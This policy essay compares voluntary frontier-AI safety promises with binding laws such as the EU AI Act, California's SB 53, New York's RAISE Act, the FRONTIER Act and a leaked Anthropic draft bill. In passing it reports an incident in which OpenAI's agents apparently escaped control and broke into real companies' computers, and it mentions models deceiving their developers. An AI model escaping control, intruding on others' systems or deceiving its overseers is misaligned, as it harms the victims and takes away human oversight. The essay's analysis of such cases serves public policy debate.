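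The largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is the government's authority to intervene. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. No American agency has the same routine authority over a frontier model. The oil commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) concluded that offshore companies would not reduce their risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough either. Self-regulation needs someone who can threaten penalties, though not necessarily a regulator, since the NIH did well enough with its control over research funding.

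AI companies' biggest advantage in regulating themselves is that there are few of them. Six signed the Accord, compared with about 180 members of the chemical association and 22 of INPO today. A small group of chief executives can shame each other, but they can also fix prices, which is one reason antitrust officials distrust them. Some of their strongest competitors are in China and aren't part of the group.

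Nuclear operators found a way round that last problem. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they founded a worldwide association. INPO now runs its Atlanta centre, whose members include two Chinese companies. Operators exchange inspectors and failure reports across borders. It helps that Chinese and American reactors don't compete for customers, but INPO reports that American export controls have still limited what it can share.

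## What do binding rules add, and what do they cost?

Binding rules apply even to companies that would never sign a voluntary commitment, and they let a public authority demand evidence and punish violations. The laws in place at the end of 2026 make modest use of these advantages. California's law mostly requires AI companies to follow safety plans they write themselves, and the maximum fine for one violation is less than half an hour's revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion a year. Stronger rules could do more, but those that would slow a race the most would also have the greatest drawbacks.

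### Three laws that turned promises into duties

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to comply, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act.

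California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but concluded that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and takes in over $500 million a year must publish a framework and comply with it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. A delay like Google's with its Gemini 2.5 Pro report would probably break the law today, though Google could argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts.

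Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments it closely resembles California's law. Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
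| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Once voluntary, now required | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, security, incident reports | A published framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
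| Enforcement by December 2026 | Apparently no fines yet | An investigation of OpenAI, but apparently no penalty | None possible yet |

### What a promise gains by becoming law

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the EU's AI Act binds both companies. xAI also sued California over a law that requires AI companies to post a summary of their training data. The American Bazaar reports that a judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

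Law can also make a company hand over evidence. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to that office. But SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the committee says the bill also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish their assessments of models they use internally. Companies have to send the state only a confidential summary of those assessments. An embedded evaluator on METR's payroll would probably have no protection under SB 53 either, since it covers only the AI company's own employees.

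The committee also records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Suppose a lab with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $385 million a week, could launch a model a week early by skipping a required report. If the model raised revenue by 10 per cent, the lab would gain about $38 million from the extra week. For a single violation, California could fine it up to $1 million and the EU up to $600 million. A penalty ends a prisoner's dilemma only if it exceeds what a lab gains by racing, and by this rough estimate only the EU's is large enough. The comparison somewhat understates California's deterrent, because a court could find several violations and companies also want to avoid being sued by a state.

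Laws are usually harder to abandon than promises, but California's SB 53 does little to hold a company to a particular promise. It mainly requires companies to be honest about their current plans. A lab may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause unilaterally, and nothing in it prevented the change.

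Laws can also change when politics or markets do. Colorado replaced its AI law with a much narrower one in May 2026. A judge had already put enforcement of the original on hold while xAI challenged it (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Congress could override the California, New York and Illinois laws all at once. But a company can weaken its own policy in an internal meeting, without the public vote a legislature needs to weaken a law.

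### The hack that California's law missed

The first alleged breach of SB 53 came as early as February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. In Fortune (2026), the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". In September the group also accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

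The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap in SB 53. Under the law, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, but not in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's agents broke into real companies' computers but hurt nobody, so the company apparently had no duty to report the attack.

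The committee's analysis shows that this gap came from amendments to the original draft, which narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has since called the gap a mistake (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

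California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate anyway. He opened a formal inquiry into the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI signed the Accord in Washington the same day. OpenAI could decide how much to tell an auditor under the Accord, but it needs a court's help to refuse a subpoena.

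### What the labs want from Congress

In mid-2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published proposals within about five weeks of each other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release and disagreed mainly about whether the government should make the final decision. Amodei has since gone further, and his company has also circulated a weaker proposal.

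| Proposal | Who checks the models | How a dangerous model is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Reviews start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling |
| Altman | An American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries | The forum denies access to markets and frontier models |
| Amodei, June | A public agency, or private evaluators it authorises | The government blocks the release |
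| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | The department persuades a federal court |
| Amodei, November | The government or licensed evaluators, plus evaluators inside each lab | Regulators block a release or even internal training |

Altman's proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. His is the only one of these proposals designed to apply internationally, which matters because a purely American law can't stop a lab abroad. It is also the hardest to set up, since governments would have to agree on who gets certified.

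The framework that Anthropic published alongside Dario Amodei's June essay would apply to models above 10²⁵ calculations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. It ties fines to worldwide revenue and increases them for repeat offenders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that labs could not choose the most lenient one.

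Amodei's November essay adds two ideas that no existing law contains. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains that a lab would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Such a law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had kept up. Labs would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only at release.

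The waiting period shows what law could add even for a willing company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days, but the company has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on labs to keep pace with rivals. If that is right, competition has made Anthropic's wait at least 46 days shorter than Amodei recommends. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it, but a law could impose the longer wait on every American lab at once.

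### The draft that Politico published

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety campaigners compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced with four colleagues in July.

The two proposals differ partly in who may act as an evaluator. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license verifiers that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act. Anthropic's draft sets no such standards, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects they would then compete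 to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic warned about this "evaluator shopping" in June.

Stopping a model would also be difficult. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the power to do so covers only foreseeable and imminent risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer. The draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

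Both bills would override the state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would never let the Commerce Department set its own safety standards. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

Anthropic has a partial defence. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to revise the part on state laws. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and with handling escapes from containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. Anthropic also had reason to fear arbitrary decisions by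 officials, because Washington had restricted its models that summer. But a law could guard against political favouritism without letting evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's own June framework shows.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a very different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, argues that it would criminalise today's AI. The bill covers what happens if nobody can make superintelligent AI safe, which the company proposals mostly leave open. But it would need a workable definition of superintelligence, and the problem of foreign rivals is most acute when one country imposes a ban. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that improves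 itself, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is much closer to Amodei's speed limit than the original bill was.

### The case against legislating

Congress is slow. In June Amodei compared American politics to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and worried that even the early moves towards regulation were a year behind the technology. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it there in September. States can move faster, at least when a law requires little. California's legislature received SB 53 in January 2025 and the governor signed it that September, but he had vetoed a stronger bill the year before.

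The government has intervened even without a law. Axios reports that cybersecurity fears led the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Improvised rules are harder for companies to predict than rules set out in a statute.

The objection that rules go out of date has better support, since a major incident fell outside SB 53 within seven months of the law taking effect. One remedy is to let an agency update the details. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review their requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, and withdraw a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. It also counts any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. But the bill lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it.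 As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to act again to cover them.

Small companies have less to fear from these laws than critics often suggest. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so reaching 10²⁶ calculations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs around $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips make it cheaper, but a company that can afford it is not a small start-up. The FRONTIER Act reserves its toughest checks for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The sponsors stress this in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

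Open-source developers have a more serious complaint, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The EU excuses open models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. A law that required reliable safeguards throughout a model's life would in effect ban the release of the most powerful open models. Some people would welcome that, while others would see it as handing the technology to a few large companies. Changing the threshold at which the rules apply wouldn't settle that disagreement.

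Those large companies can also shape the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. The smaller fine and missing audits are what people who fear regulatory capture would predict. That is a good reason to watch legislators closely, but a weak reason to rely on promises instead, since companies write those with even less interference. Lawmaking is also more public. The committee published a list of what legislators had cut from SB 53, and although critics could attack Anthropic's bill only because somebody leaked it, any bill has to become public before Congress can vote on it.

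How much a law hurts national competitiveness depends on what it requires. Publishing a framework takes staff time but shouldn't delay a model by months, as a mandatory wait could. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, and a few more waits would use up the rest. The loss would be smaller in practice, because labs could continue their research with older models and Chinese labs would have less to copy. Even so, this is the strongest objection to the speed limit, and Amodei's answer relies on export controls and an eventual agreement with China.

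### When industry drafts and the state enforces

The EU's code of practice is the most developed example of co-regulation for AI. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. A company that follows the code has a simpler way to show that it obeys the AI Act, while one that refuses must show this by other means.

The code has also helped where the Act's wording is too narrow. The Act defines a serious incident in terms suited to AI systems, meaning finished products, but some of the worst dangers come from the underlying models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on that definition could defeat the purpose of the duty to report incidents, and cites the code to support a broader reading. Experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend a statute, but a company facing a large fine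 could still ask a court to apply the Act's narrower definition.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own tests, and the government would decide whether they were good enough to earn it a licence. For the largest developers, the verifier would judge whether the safety framework was adequate, while an auditor under the Accord checks only that a company's controls work as the company intended. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would be hard to apply, because a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a risk of disaster that could be, say, 1 per cent but that nobody knows how to estimate. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a lab would have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

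The state also needs enough staff to enforce its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, to test models before release. The office couldn't block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so if it were understaffed, the required test would only delay release briefly. The Institute also questions whether private evaluators are the practical choice, since with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent. That team would still have to hire people whom the labs can pay far more.

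### Do promises delay the law or prepare for it?

SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary promises make binding rules easier to adopt. Its findings cite the frameworks that companies had already adopted, and the contents it requires resemble those of the better frameworks. Legislators could see that the requirements were feasible, and companies that had kept their promises had little new to do. Anthropic, which had published the first framework, supported the bill.

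The same history also supports the opposite view. A law modelled on what companies already do will require little more of them, and California proposals that went further, such as compulsory audits, did not become law. No federal law has yet replaced the 2023 voluntary commitments. Mollenkamp reported that the first version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill appeared in June 2026, days after Trump had ordered voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Opponents of the bill could cite those reviews as a reason to wait, though it is unclear how many votes that would change. Voluntary measures were not the bill's only obstacle, since industry, civil society and labour groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

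A weak law can delay a stronger one in much the same way. Hashim fears that Anthropic's bill would block tougher regulation when Congress is unusually willing to consider it. The risk is greater if a federal law overrides state laws, because California could no longer fix a gap like the one Wiener regrets. In his November essay, Amodei asked for federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed, nearly the reverse of what Anthropic's October draft had proposed. Such a minimum would remove much of this danger.

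Accidents may influence the timing of binding rules more than voluntary promises do. OpenAI had kept its framework for years while opposing SB 53, and changed its position within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. That same week, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned the escape of an AI system when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. The bill had been in draft since June, before the attack, but the attack gave its sponsors an example that companies couldn't dismiss as hypothetical.
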